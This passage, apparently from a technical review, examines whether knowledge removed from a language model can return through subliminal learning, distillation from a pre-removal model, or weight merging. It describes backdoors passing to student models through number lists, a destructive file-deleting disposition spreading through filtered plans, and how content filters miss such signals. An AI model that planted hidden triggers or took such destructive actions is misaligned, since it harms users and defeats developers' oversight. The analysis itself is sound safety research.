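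The argument guarantees the direction in which the student moves for small steps, but not how far it moves. It assumes that the student matches the teacher's probabilities. If the student learns from sampled text instead, the argument holds only on average, just as the student in the earlier cooking example learned about arrowroot only over many samples. The argument also doesn't prove that transfer between unrelated models is impossible, although Cloud and colleagues found none, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary.

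The same algebra applies to the running example, with −δ as the direction from θ_clean to θ_old. If δ is small, a training step on any text that brings the cleaned model's outputs closer to θ_old's cannot move its weights further from θ_old along that direction, and will usually move them closer. This is an inference from the argument, not an experimental finding. Because −δ combines millions of separate changes, a small movement along it need not restore any particular fact.

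### What in the numbers carries the preference

The argument does not establish which features of a list of numbers change the student. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the teacher's preference still passed to the student when they trained without such tokens. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving those positions out of the training loss removed most of the effect.

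Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, object that both accounts locate the signal without explaining how it changes the student. Their explanation uses a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They calculated the vector as the average difference that the cat prompt made to the teacher's activations. When they kept the prompt but cancelled this difference while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the researchers replaced the prompt with the vector.

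Training had also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Resetting that one direction to its original value removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect. This account helps with a gap in the argument about starting weights. In the number experiment, the teacher's preference comes from a prompt, and its weights never change. But if the prompt acts like a fixed vector, it has roughly the same effect as a small change to the weights.

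Blank and colleagues could also predict which preferences would pass to the student. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the teacher's vector to the original model never made it name the animal, and none of these four preferences reached the student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports a similar correlation in Pythia, a family of small open models, but the researchers could no longer detect it after controlling for how strongly each teacher showed its preference. Simply questioning the teacher may therefore be a more useful predictor than the vector.

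The same study tested a simpler explanation, that a teacher with a preference uses some numbers more often. The researchers counted the first number in each of 10,000 answers from the teacher. They then took number lists from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt. In Pythia models, the resulting lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as the teacher's real lists did. In OLMo, another open family, they passed on 5 to 36 per cent as much.

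In earlier experiments by Cloud, Schrodi and their colleagues, shuffling removed most of the effect in larger models trained to follow instructions, so the importance of order seems to vary between models. Number frequencies and divergence tokens are features of the data, while a steering vector is something the student learns, so these accounts conflict less than their papers sometimes suggest.

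### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Most of these experiments trained the student through a low-rank (LoRA) adapter. The adapter's rank sets how many independent directions each block of weights can change in. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of this method. They found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, and that both transferred less well at much lower or higher ranks. They found no transfer with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

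The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers had the same default system prompt in training and in the test. With no system prompt in the test, it named them in 12.9 per cent. Another student, trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time under that prompt and 0.9 per cent under the default one. This makes the effect fragile but also easy to miss, since a developer who tests under one prompt learns little about how the model behaves under others.

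Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models of seven or eight billion parameters. They also reported that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, and in their experiments a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the weak signal from the preference.

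Two later studies contradict both claims in their general form. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer under full fine-tuning with plain SGD, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The model was Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and no instruction training. The researchers measured the model's probability for the animal directly, which can reveal a shift too small to change the model's answers. Their result disproves the claim that adapters are necessary, but it is not evidence that full fine-tuning passes on much of a preference in a large commercial model.

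*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to settling the dispute because it uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the studies that had found no transfer. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer of the preference was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose.

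The amount of data mattered just as much. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher told to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. The higher-rank students showed less of the preference after 40 passes over 10,000 lists than after two passes over 25,800. Plain SGD also passed on the preference with 100,000 different lists, but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

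Low rank and more varied data are both forms of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples one by one. Feng and colleagues also tried an explicit penalty on the size of the weight changes. With only 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference, but adding the penalty made the preference about as strong as in a rank-8 student. They tentatively suggest that a student with enough freedom memorises the lists, while a constrained student has to fit them all with a simple change, such as a preference for cats.

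Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly while the student still wrote coherent answers. Their figures therefore show what can happen under conditions that favour transfer, and an ordinary training run may pass on less. Even so, the earlier null results give little reassurance to a developer who trains on hundreds of thousands of generated examples. The developer also cannot assume that a small adapter and small weight changes reduce the risk.

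### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested whether a shared start is necessary by comparing pairs of models that differed in one or more respects. It measured the increase in the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal, relative to a matched control. The table shows the share of training runs in which the student beat every control and the size of the increase in those runs only.

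| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase (percentage points) | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
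| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Traits can pass between different models without shared initial weights, since far more runs beat every control than chance would produce. However, the transfer is much weaker than between models that share initial weights. The median increase of 0.8 points covers only the 19 per cent of runs that beat every control, so the typical increase was probably smaller. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

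θ_old and θ_clean are closer than any two different models in the table, because one is an edited copy of the other. The rows for the same model are probably the best guide to them, although nobody seems to have run the experiment with an unlearned student. A developer who removes knowledge by filtering the data and retraining from new random weights also breaks this link. On this evidence, that should greatly weaken subliminal transfer from the old model, which is a further advantage of filtering over unlearning.

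Published descriptions are not always right about which models share initial weights. Some of the published Pythia variants were supposed to have different initial weights, but the researchers checked the models, found that the initial weights were the same, and had to train new variants.

Differences between the models were less of a barrier in on-policy distillation, where a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Among Pythia-160M variants, pairs of the same model did not consistently show stronger transfer than pairs of different models. Much of this transfer is easier to explain than transfer in the number experiment, because the student receives the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most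 probable tokens, transfer between pairs of the same model fell sharply but did not vanish. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

A model that passes on preferences well may still acquire them poorly. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Very early checkpoints could teach fully trained students but learned almost nothing from fully trained teachers. An old or small teacher's weakness therefore does not make it safer, and a test in one direction does not predict the result in the other.

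### What filters miss and what the weights reveal

A content filter examines documents one at a time, and no single document in the number experiment has anything wrong with it. If the preference lies in how often certain numbers occur, detecting it requires comparing thousands of lists with lists from a model without the preference. Even a complete analysis of the data would not be enough to predict how much of the preference a student model will acquire, because that depends on the rank, the learning rate and the number of examples.

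The questions and answers in the running example are closer to phantom transfer, a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary requests. Feng and colleagues recount that Draganov and colleagues removed every answer that referred to the teacher's favourite country, religion or politician, using fixed rules and a language model told what to look for. The preference still passed, even to models from other families. Later researchers found that the remaining answers contained faint cues to the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading. A better filter might therefore remove part of the signal from ordinary prose, but the number experiment shows that a preference can pass without such cues.

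A filter's rejection rate can hint that a trait is being passed on. In the on-policy experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the filter for animal words rejected about a quarter of the continuations from students whose teacher had a preference, but only about one in 25 from the controls. A developer who counts rejections could notice this difference, but only if they filter for the right subject and have a control for comparison.

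The student's weights provide more direct evidence. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that they call a weight lens, which needs neither the training data nor any answers from the student. For each candidate word w, they find the direction τ_w that distinguishes the word in the original model's activations. They then measure how much of the student's weight change writes in that direction:

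s(w) = Σ_m ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

where ΔW_m is the change that training made to weight matrix m. The word with the highest score is the method's guess at the hidden trait.

The weight lens ranked 12,688 English words for each of 30 students that had acquired a preference for one of three animals or three colours. The correct word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. In the other six cases a closely related word came first, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. When the candidates were limited to 30 animals or colours, the weight lens ranked the correct one first for 25 students, while the best ranking based on the probabilities of the students' answers to questions did so for 17.

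The method always ranks some word first, even for a student with no hidden trait, so it also needs a way to recognise such students. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's scores with those of ten students trained on neutral numbers. With the full list of English words, this comparison separated all 54 students with a trait from the neutral ones.

These results are impressive but narrow. Most of the students were versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that had trained through adapters on 100,000 number lists and had acquired a trait that one word can name. The method can also be applied to full fine-tuning if the weights from before and after training are available to subtract, but Amjith and colleagues did not test this. It may work less well there, because Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on large datasets can pass on a preference without concentrating the weight change in a few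 directions.

The developer in the running example has the weights from before and after training on θ_old's answers, and could search the difference between them for the names of pathogens. An outsider with only the final model could not do this, because the search needs both sets of weights. A high score for a name would suggest that the training made the model more likely to mention that pathogen, which is different from being able to explain how to enhance it.

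## Whether skills and facts also travel through unrelated data

One sentence in a prompt is enough to make a model prefer wolves, but a model that doesn't know how to enhance a pathogen needs either the instructions or a good deal of training to learn it. In October 2026, two teams published experiments on whether unrelated data can pass on something closer to knowledge than a preference.

### A skill the student could not have had

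In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) invented a skill that no model could have learned from the internet. They built a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters, which turns four whole numbers into four others. They then fine-tuned a teacher, a copy of the 35-billion-parameter open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs.

The teacher next wrote text unrelated to the network: 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The researchers discarded any continuation or answer that contained a digit or a word from the task. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Those probabilities might still have revealed the task, so the researchers removed digits, number words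 and task words from them too.

The table shows how well each method predicted the network's outputs for 3,000 new inputs. R² is the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output.

| Method | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the average output | 0.00 | 5.46 |
| Student trained on the teacher's sampled text | 0.00 | 5.88 |
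| Linear formula fitted to the 50,000 examples | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |

A student could score above zero just by learning that one output tends to rise with one input, so the linear formula serves as a baseline. To beat it, the student has to learn some of the network's more complicated behaviour.

The score of 0.38 is the best of three. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks, and the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas at 0.27 and 0.26. Averaged over all three networks, the students and the formulas score almost the same. So there is little evidence that a student can learn the complicated part of a new function. There is much better evidence that it can learn some of the function, because the students did about as well as the formulas without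 the 50,000 worked examples the formulas were given.

The student trained on sampled text learned only the format. All its answers were four whole numbers, compared with 3 in 3,000 before training, but the numbers were no better than guesses. The generated questions and answers in the running example are also sampled text.

The researchers also checked whether the student already had the skill and only needed prompting. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, the average error was still 5.59, worse than always answering with the mean. A steering vector fitted directly to the task did about as well as the student on ordinary inputs, with an R² of 0.39. But when the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the vector's R² fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. The steering-vector account of subliminal learning, which fits animal preferences well, may therefore be incomplete for skills.

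### A skill the student already had in part

In a second experiment, models counted how often a given letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words. The original model was right 27.3 per cent of the time, and the teacher, after fine-tuning on 39,600 examples, was right 97.6 per cent. The teacher then answered Alpaca instructions, and the researchers removed every prompt or answer that mentioned counting letters or spelling.

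A student trained on 11,000 of these answers, as ordinary text, counted correctly 44.1 per cent of the time. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6 per cent, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's extra training. Better prompting alone does not explain it, since the best of several prompts raised the original model's score only to 29.8 per cent.

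The effect was larger, with the student reaching 59.8 per cent, when the adapters of both teacher and student changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. That student also got 11.1 per cent right when the correct count was between 11 and 15, higher than any count in the teacher's training examples. Dubiński and colleagues say that restricting adapters this way is not standard practice, so 44.1 per cent is probably the better guide to an ordinary training run.

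Here 11,000 sampled answers were enough, whereas a student learned only the random network's format from 260,000 pieces of sampled text. The most likely reason for the difference is that the model here could already count letters, though badly. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may amplify what a model already has.

The skill did not transfer to a different model. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5 per cent after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after training on the control answers. It could learn the task, because direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found weak transfer of preferences between unrelated models, so a failure with one pair of models doesn't prove that skills never transfer.

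### A rule that applies only sometimes

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then trained three students only on lists of numbers generated by the teachers. The students answered in French for an average of 23.5 per cent of prompts with a female name, ranging from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent. They never did so for prompts with a male name or no name.

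The students did nearly as well, at 20.2 per cent, with female names that the teachers had never seen in training. They had therefore learned a general rule. If they had learned a list of particular names, which would be closer to learning facts, the new names should have had little effect.

The set-up favoured transfer, because the students saw the teachers' probabilities and the researchers kept only the half of the number lists most characteristic of each teacher. With sampled numbers alone, a student needed about 3.4 million examples before it answered in French at all. Its share of French answers peaked at 17.0 per cent and had fallen to 8.5 per cent by the end of training. Transfer also depended on the choice of adapter. When rank-8 adapters covered all the layers instead of just the attention layers, French answers never rose above 1 per cent.

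*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested a different backdoor, which made the teacher refuse requests containing a trigger word. Students trained on 3,000 sampled texts refused 1.72 per cent of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the original models did. This doesn't contradict the French result, because Dubiński and colleagues used over a thousand times as much sampled data.

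Students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused up to 85.5 per cent of the time. But the trigger in that case consisted of common words from the distillation data, such as "name" and "many", so the data were not wholly unrelated to the backdoor.

### Do test scores pass through lists of numbers?

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* extends the data-laundering study described earlier, and its main claim is about knowledge. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher on one of two multiple-choice tests, either GPQA (very hard science questions) or ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They then trained students through four channels, combining two kinds of data with two kinds of distillation. The data were either lists of numbers or answers to general questions from the public Dolly collection. The students learned either from the sampled text or from the teacher's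 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at each position.

On GPQA, 15 of the 16 combinations of student and channel improved on the original model, by up to 6.57 percentage points. But the part of GPQA used for the test, called Diamond, has only 198 questions. The standard error of a score is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With p at 0.27 and n at 198, that is about 3.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gain should exceed roughly 9 points before anyone rules out luck at the usual 95 per cent level. None of the 16 does.

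This calculation is a little too strict, because both models answered the same questions and some of the chance variation cancels out. The largest gain, 13 questions, would pass a paired test if fewer than about 40 of the 198 questions were answered correctly by only one of the two models, but the scores alone do not show whether that was so. The 15 positive results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all four results for each student are measured from the same starting score, and one unluckily low starting score would make all four look like gains. The original models scored between 24 and 29 per cent, which is about what guessing would achieve.

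For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, Mansurov and colleagues ran a better comparison by repeating each channel with a clean teacher, which had not trained on the test. The table shows how many points higher the student of the test-trained teacher scored than the student of the clean one. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, which lowers the corresponding margin for chance to about 4 points.

| Channel | GPQA lead, points (questions) | ARC-Challenge lead, points (questions) |
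|---|---|---|
| Numbers, sampled text | 1.52 (3) | 8.87 (104) |
| Numbers, probabilities | 1.01 (2) | 3.50 (41) |
| Dolly, sampled text | 5.05 (10) | 8.02 (94) |
| Dolly, probabilities | 4.04 (8) | 7.68 (90) |

On GPQA, the evidence for transfer through sampled lists of numbers is a difference of three questions, which is too small to pass a paired test whatever the other answers were. The ARC-Challenge results are much stronger evidence. Three of the four leads are well outside the margin of error, and the teacher had not trained on the test questions. Part of the 8.87-point lead arose because the clean teacher made its student worse, but the other student still gained 6.31 points over the original model.

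The result did not extend to Gemma, Google's family of open models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight Gemma results ranged from a loss of 0.94 points to a gain of 0.77. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4B had little room to improve because it started at 89.42 per cent, but Gemma-2B started at 77.82 per cent and had more room. A simpler explanation for both students may be that the Gemma teacher apparently had no gains to pass on. After training on the test, it scored 88.57 per cent, slightly less than before.

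It is also unclear what Qwen3-0.6B learned. The researchers trained the teacher to answer each question with a single letter and tested the student in the same format. A small model that starts at 50 per cent could gain several points by getting better at choosing among lettered options, without learning any science. Comparison with the clean teacher doesn't rule this out, because that teacher had no training in the format. A teacher trained on multiple-choice questions about, say, film history would be a better control. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the margins above don't account for variation between runs.

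### Dispositions in more ordinary data

Three other studies used data closer to what a developer might train on. All three concern dispositions, meaning what a model tends to choose, rather than what it knows.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for tasks that needed no deletion. They discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool. Students trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The style of the plans accounted for some of that increase, since a control student whose teacher had learned only reversible actions still reached 6.9 per cent. The three training runs gave 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent, so a result from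 a single run can be misleading.

The study also raises the possibility that the selection of tasks left after filtering held information about the teacher, because the filter discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's plans and did so unevenly. Nobody could see that by reading the plans one at a time. The effect persisted with larger models, where the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

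Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, gave two copies of one teacher model opposite attitudes to risking human harm, then trained students only on the teachers' correct answers to science and other reasoning questions. In a test of workplace decisions, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the cautious teacher avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases, compared with 31.0 per cent for a student of the other teacher. The gap was nearly as wide with a student model from IBM's Granite family. A gap remained even when another model rewrote the answers before training.

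The same problem arises when the teacher does the rewriting. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) asked a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase sentences. Training another copy on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases, and by 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. A developer in the running example who trained on clean, human-written text reworded by θ_old would therefore still be training on θ_old's output.

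### What this means for removed knowledge

Unrelated data might bring back removed knowledge by reviving a skill that is still in the weights, implanting a skill that the student has never had, or transmitting specific facts, such as the steps of a laboratory protocol.

Revival has the most support. The letter-counting result shows that a teacher's unrelated text can strengthen a weak skill, and other experiments show that suppressed knowledge can return without a knowledgeable teacher. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes models that had unlearned WMDP's biology papers and regained some of the knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. In its own tests, even harmless data had some effect, and data closer to the unlearned material had more. As described earlier, Yoon and colleagues attribute much of this kind of recovery to sentence form rather than topic.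 Questions and answers from θ_old might therefore revive suppressed knowledge both because the model is trained further and because θ_old wrote the text.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) proposes two explanations for why erased knowledge can return without training on relevant data. The researchers erased one logical clause from a network, and it came back when they fine-tuned the network on other clauses. Erasure may change the weights so little that almost any further change can undo it. Alternatively, the erased clause may share features with the others, so that training on those pushes the weights back towards their old values. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers compared the change made by later training with the change that would have reversed the erasure.

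A developer who has kept θ_old can make the same comparison. If Δ is the change in the weights during later training, then

cos = −(Δ · δ) / (‖Δ‖ ‖δ‖)

is 1 if the training moved the cleaned model straight back towards θ_old, and close to 0 if it moved in an unrelated direction. A clearly positive value would be a reason to repeat the knowledge test. It would not prove that any particular knowledge had returned, and a value near zero would not prove that none had, because a small change in the right place may be enough.

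In the running example, the cleaned model passed its relearning test. If that test was sound, there is little left to revive, and the developer should worry more about implanting. In the random-network experiment, a teacher's probabilities implanted part of a new skill through unrelated text, while sampled text implanted only the format. The ARC-Challenge gain is the only sign that sampled text might do more, and the student in that case could already answer half the questions correctly. On present evidence, distilling programming from θ_old's probabilities is more likely to implant a skill than training on its filtered answers.

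There is no reliable evidence that specific facts transfer through unrelated text. GPQA would have been the best test, because the teachers had trained on the same questions used to test the students, but the gains are too small to interpret. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) gives the strongest reason to think that such transfer might be possible. The researchers had small networks memorise arbitrary pairs of inputs and labels, then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for only some of the inputs. The students learned something about the pairs they had not seen, so memorised facts can leak through a teacher's probabilities, at least when the student trains on inputs from the same collection. The result may not extend to less closely related data, such as Python code from a teacher that has memorised facts about virology.

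Small errors also matter more in a protocol than in the skills tested in these experiments. A student that has half learned the random network gives roughly right answers, but a procedure with one wrong temperature may fail. If a procedure has 20 details and a student gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, it will produce the whole procedure correctly about 12 per cent of the time. A skilled user could correct some of the mistakes, so partial knowledge is not harmless, but every student here scored far below 90 per cent on any skill it had acquired from unrelated data.

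### Why some students leave the knowledge behind

Lee and colleagues found that distillation does not transfer unwanted abilities to the student, which may seem to conflict with these results. The experiments differ in whether the teacher still showed the ability and in which weights the student started from.

| Experiment | Did the teacher show the ability? | Student's starting weights | Result |
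|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, unlearned teacher | Hardly | Random | Student relearned slowly |
| Lee and colleagues, English-only teacher | No | A model that knew Korean | Student relearned Korean quickly |
| Dubiński and colleagues, letter counting | Yes | The teacher's original model | Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, Nemotron | Yes | A different model | No improvement |

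In the experiments where distillation did not transfer the ability, the teacher's outputs barely reflected it, and the student started from random weights unrelated to the teacher's. The student did pick up letter counting when the teacher was good at it and both models came from the same weights. Both conditions hold in the running example, since θ_old still has the removed knowledge and θ_clean is an edited copy of θ_old. Lee and colleagues' result therefore supports distilling from a cleaned teacher into a fresh student, but it does not show that distilling from θ_old into θ_clean is safe.

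The closest published case is *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026), which describes distilling from a model's earlier checkpoint to restore skills lost in later fine-tuning. The teacher is an earlier version of the student, as θ_old is of θ_clean. But the skills were lost by accident, whereas unlearning is designed to be hard to reverse. In a similar case, where compression had damaged the model, the researchers chose distillation data to match the damaged skills.

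No published study appears to have trained an unlearned model on unrelated text generated by its pre-removal version and then tested it for the removed knowledge. The experiment would need relatively little computing power, as the letter-counting student trained on only 11,000 answers. One copy of θ_clean would train on θ_old's answers to prompts unrelated to biology, and another on θ_clean's own answers to the same prompts. If both copies regained knowledge of pathogens equally, further training alone would explain it. If the first regained more, the difference would have come from θ_old. Researchers would need to train several copies in each condition, because results varied so much between runs in the deletion experiment. They would also need to use a relearning test as well as a multiple-choice test.

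## Merging with weights saved before the removal

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, without prompts, answers or training text. In the running example, the developer averages the cleaned model with a copy of θ_old that another team has trained further in mathematics. That copy still has the knowledge of pathogens, so the average mixes uncleaned weights into the cleaned model.

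### How developers merge models

Linear merging takes a weighted average of two models, one weight at a time:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the second model. With more than two models, developers often give each an equal share.

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares eight merging methods and explains why developers use them. A separate model for each job is expensive to store and maintain. Training a single model to do every job requires all the data in one place and one training procedure, even though mathematics may benefit most from reinforcement learning and instruction following may benefit most from training on people's preferences. With merging, each team trains its own model in its own way, and the developer combines the models later. Cohere also values being able to rebalance the merged model's abilities without more training.

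Task arithmetic starts from the base model that the specialised models have in common and adds their weight differences:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n), where τ_i = θ_i − θ_base

The developer chooses λ by testing several values. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, shows that under standard assumptions a weight difference resembles a training gradient. Adding several differences is then a little like training on all the tasks at once, which helps explain why the method works and where it fails.

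TIES is designed to reduce interference between the models. It first keeps each model's largest weight changes and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction.

The table shows a small example with three models that all started from θ_old. Each model's column gives the change in each weight. The trimming step keeps each model's two largest changes.

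| Weight | Cleaned model | Maths model | Programming model | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| 3 | −0.02 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.23 |

The plain average includes a third of every change the removal made. TIES keeps the removal's full change at weight 1, where no other model made a large change, and discards its changes at the other two weights. After a TIES merge, a developer therefore can't work out from each model's share of the merge alone how much of a removal is left.

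Merging works best on models with a common ancestor. Two networks that started from different random weights may store the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Crisostomi's thesis develops a method for aligning such networks before merging. Models with a common ancestor can also merge badly. He et al. mention that merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat, both derived from Llama 2, made performance much worse.

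θ_old and θ_clean should merge easily, because one is an edited copy of the other. If the developer had filtered the training data and retrained from new random weights, a plain average with θ_old would probably produce a broken model. That would at least be easy to notice.

### How much of the removal survives

Suppose the developer merges the cleaned model with θ_old itself. Since θ_clean = θ_old + δ,

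(1 − λ)θ_clean + λθ_old = (1 − λ)(θ_old + δ) + λθ_old = θ_old + (1 − λ)δ

The merge keeps all of θ_old and scales down the removal. With λ = 0.3, 70 per cent of the removal remains. If the removal had lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.40, the merge would raise it to 0.43. A second merge with θ_old at the same λ would leave 49 per cent of the removal.

In the running example, the other model is θ_old + μ, where μ is the change from the extra training in mathematics. An equal average gives

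θ_old + ½δ + ½μ

which has half of the removal and half of the mathematics training. If the developer wants more of the mathematics and raises that model's share to 70 per cent, only 30 per cent of the removal remains. Adding μ to θ_clean would avoid this trade-off, though reusing a saved weight difference has problems of its own.

A developer can also dilute a removal without deciding to merge with an older model. Averaging several checkpoints from one training run is a common way to smooth out noise. Suppose the developer averages five checkpoints, two from before the removal and three from after it. If u_i stands for everything else that differs in checkpoint i, the result is

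⅕[(θ_old + u_1) + (θ_old + u_2) + (θ_clean + u_3) + (θ_clean + u_4) + (θ_clean + u_5)] = θ_old + ⅗δ + ū

where ū is the average of the five u_i. The final model has lost 40 per cent of the removal.

A running average of the weights, which many training programs update after every step, causes a similar problem. At each step, the program multiplies the old average by a number α just below 1 and adds 1 − α times the current weights. If nobody resets the average after the removal, the weights from before the removal still make up a share αᵗ of it after t steps. With α = 0.999, that share is 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 5,000.

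Averaging two cleaned models can weaken both removals. If one has lost biology and the other chemistry, their average has half of each removal. The average keeps the full removal if both models have the same weight change δ. In a six-expert recipe like Cohere's, if only the safety expert were cleaned, an equal average would keep one sixth of the removal. Task arithmetic from θ_old would instead keep a share equal to the scaling factor λ, regardless of the number of experts.

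A developer who notices the problem can add the missing part of δ back to the merged weights, or repeat the removal on the merged model. Repeating the removal takes more work but also deals with any relevant knowledge the other models have gained since.

### From weights to behaviour

A merged model that keeps 70 per cent of the weight change made by the removal does not necessarily have 30 per cent of the removed knowledge, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) gives the usual explanation of why merging works: models fine-tuned from the same starting point often lie in one wide, flat region of low loss, so the points between them have low loss too. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity.

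For an unlearned model, this can be true only of the abilities it has kept. On the removed material, θ_old has a low loss and θ_clean has a high one by design. The loss must rise somewhere between θ_old and θ_clean, and the effect of a merge depends on where that rise occurs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of such a merge in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*. They made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and then briefly retrained it on the other nine. Because this damaged its general abilities, they merged it with the original model. The paper's formula defines α as the unlearned model's share of the merge, but the results make sense only if α is the original's share, as in this table.

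| Original model's share | Forgotten aeroplanes (% correct) | Other CIFAR-10 classes (% correct) | ImageNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 27.5 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 42.7 | 22.4 |
| 65% | 8.8 | 63.2 | 41.2 |
| 70% | 12.8 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| 90% | 68.8 | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| 100% (original) | 69.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 |

An equal merge of the two models recognised 2.4 per cent of the aeroplanes, compared with the roughly 35 per cent expected if accuracy had risen in proportion to the original model's share of the weights. Most of the knowledge came back as that share rose from 70 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, recovered earlier. At a share of 70 per cent, the merged model had 70 per cent of the original's ImageNet accuracy but only 18 per cent of its accuracy on the aeroplanes. Merging can therefore repair much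 of the damage from unlearning before it restores most of what the developer removed.

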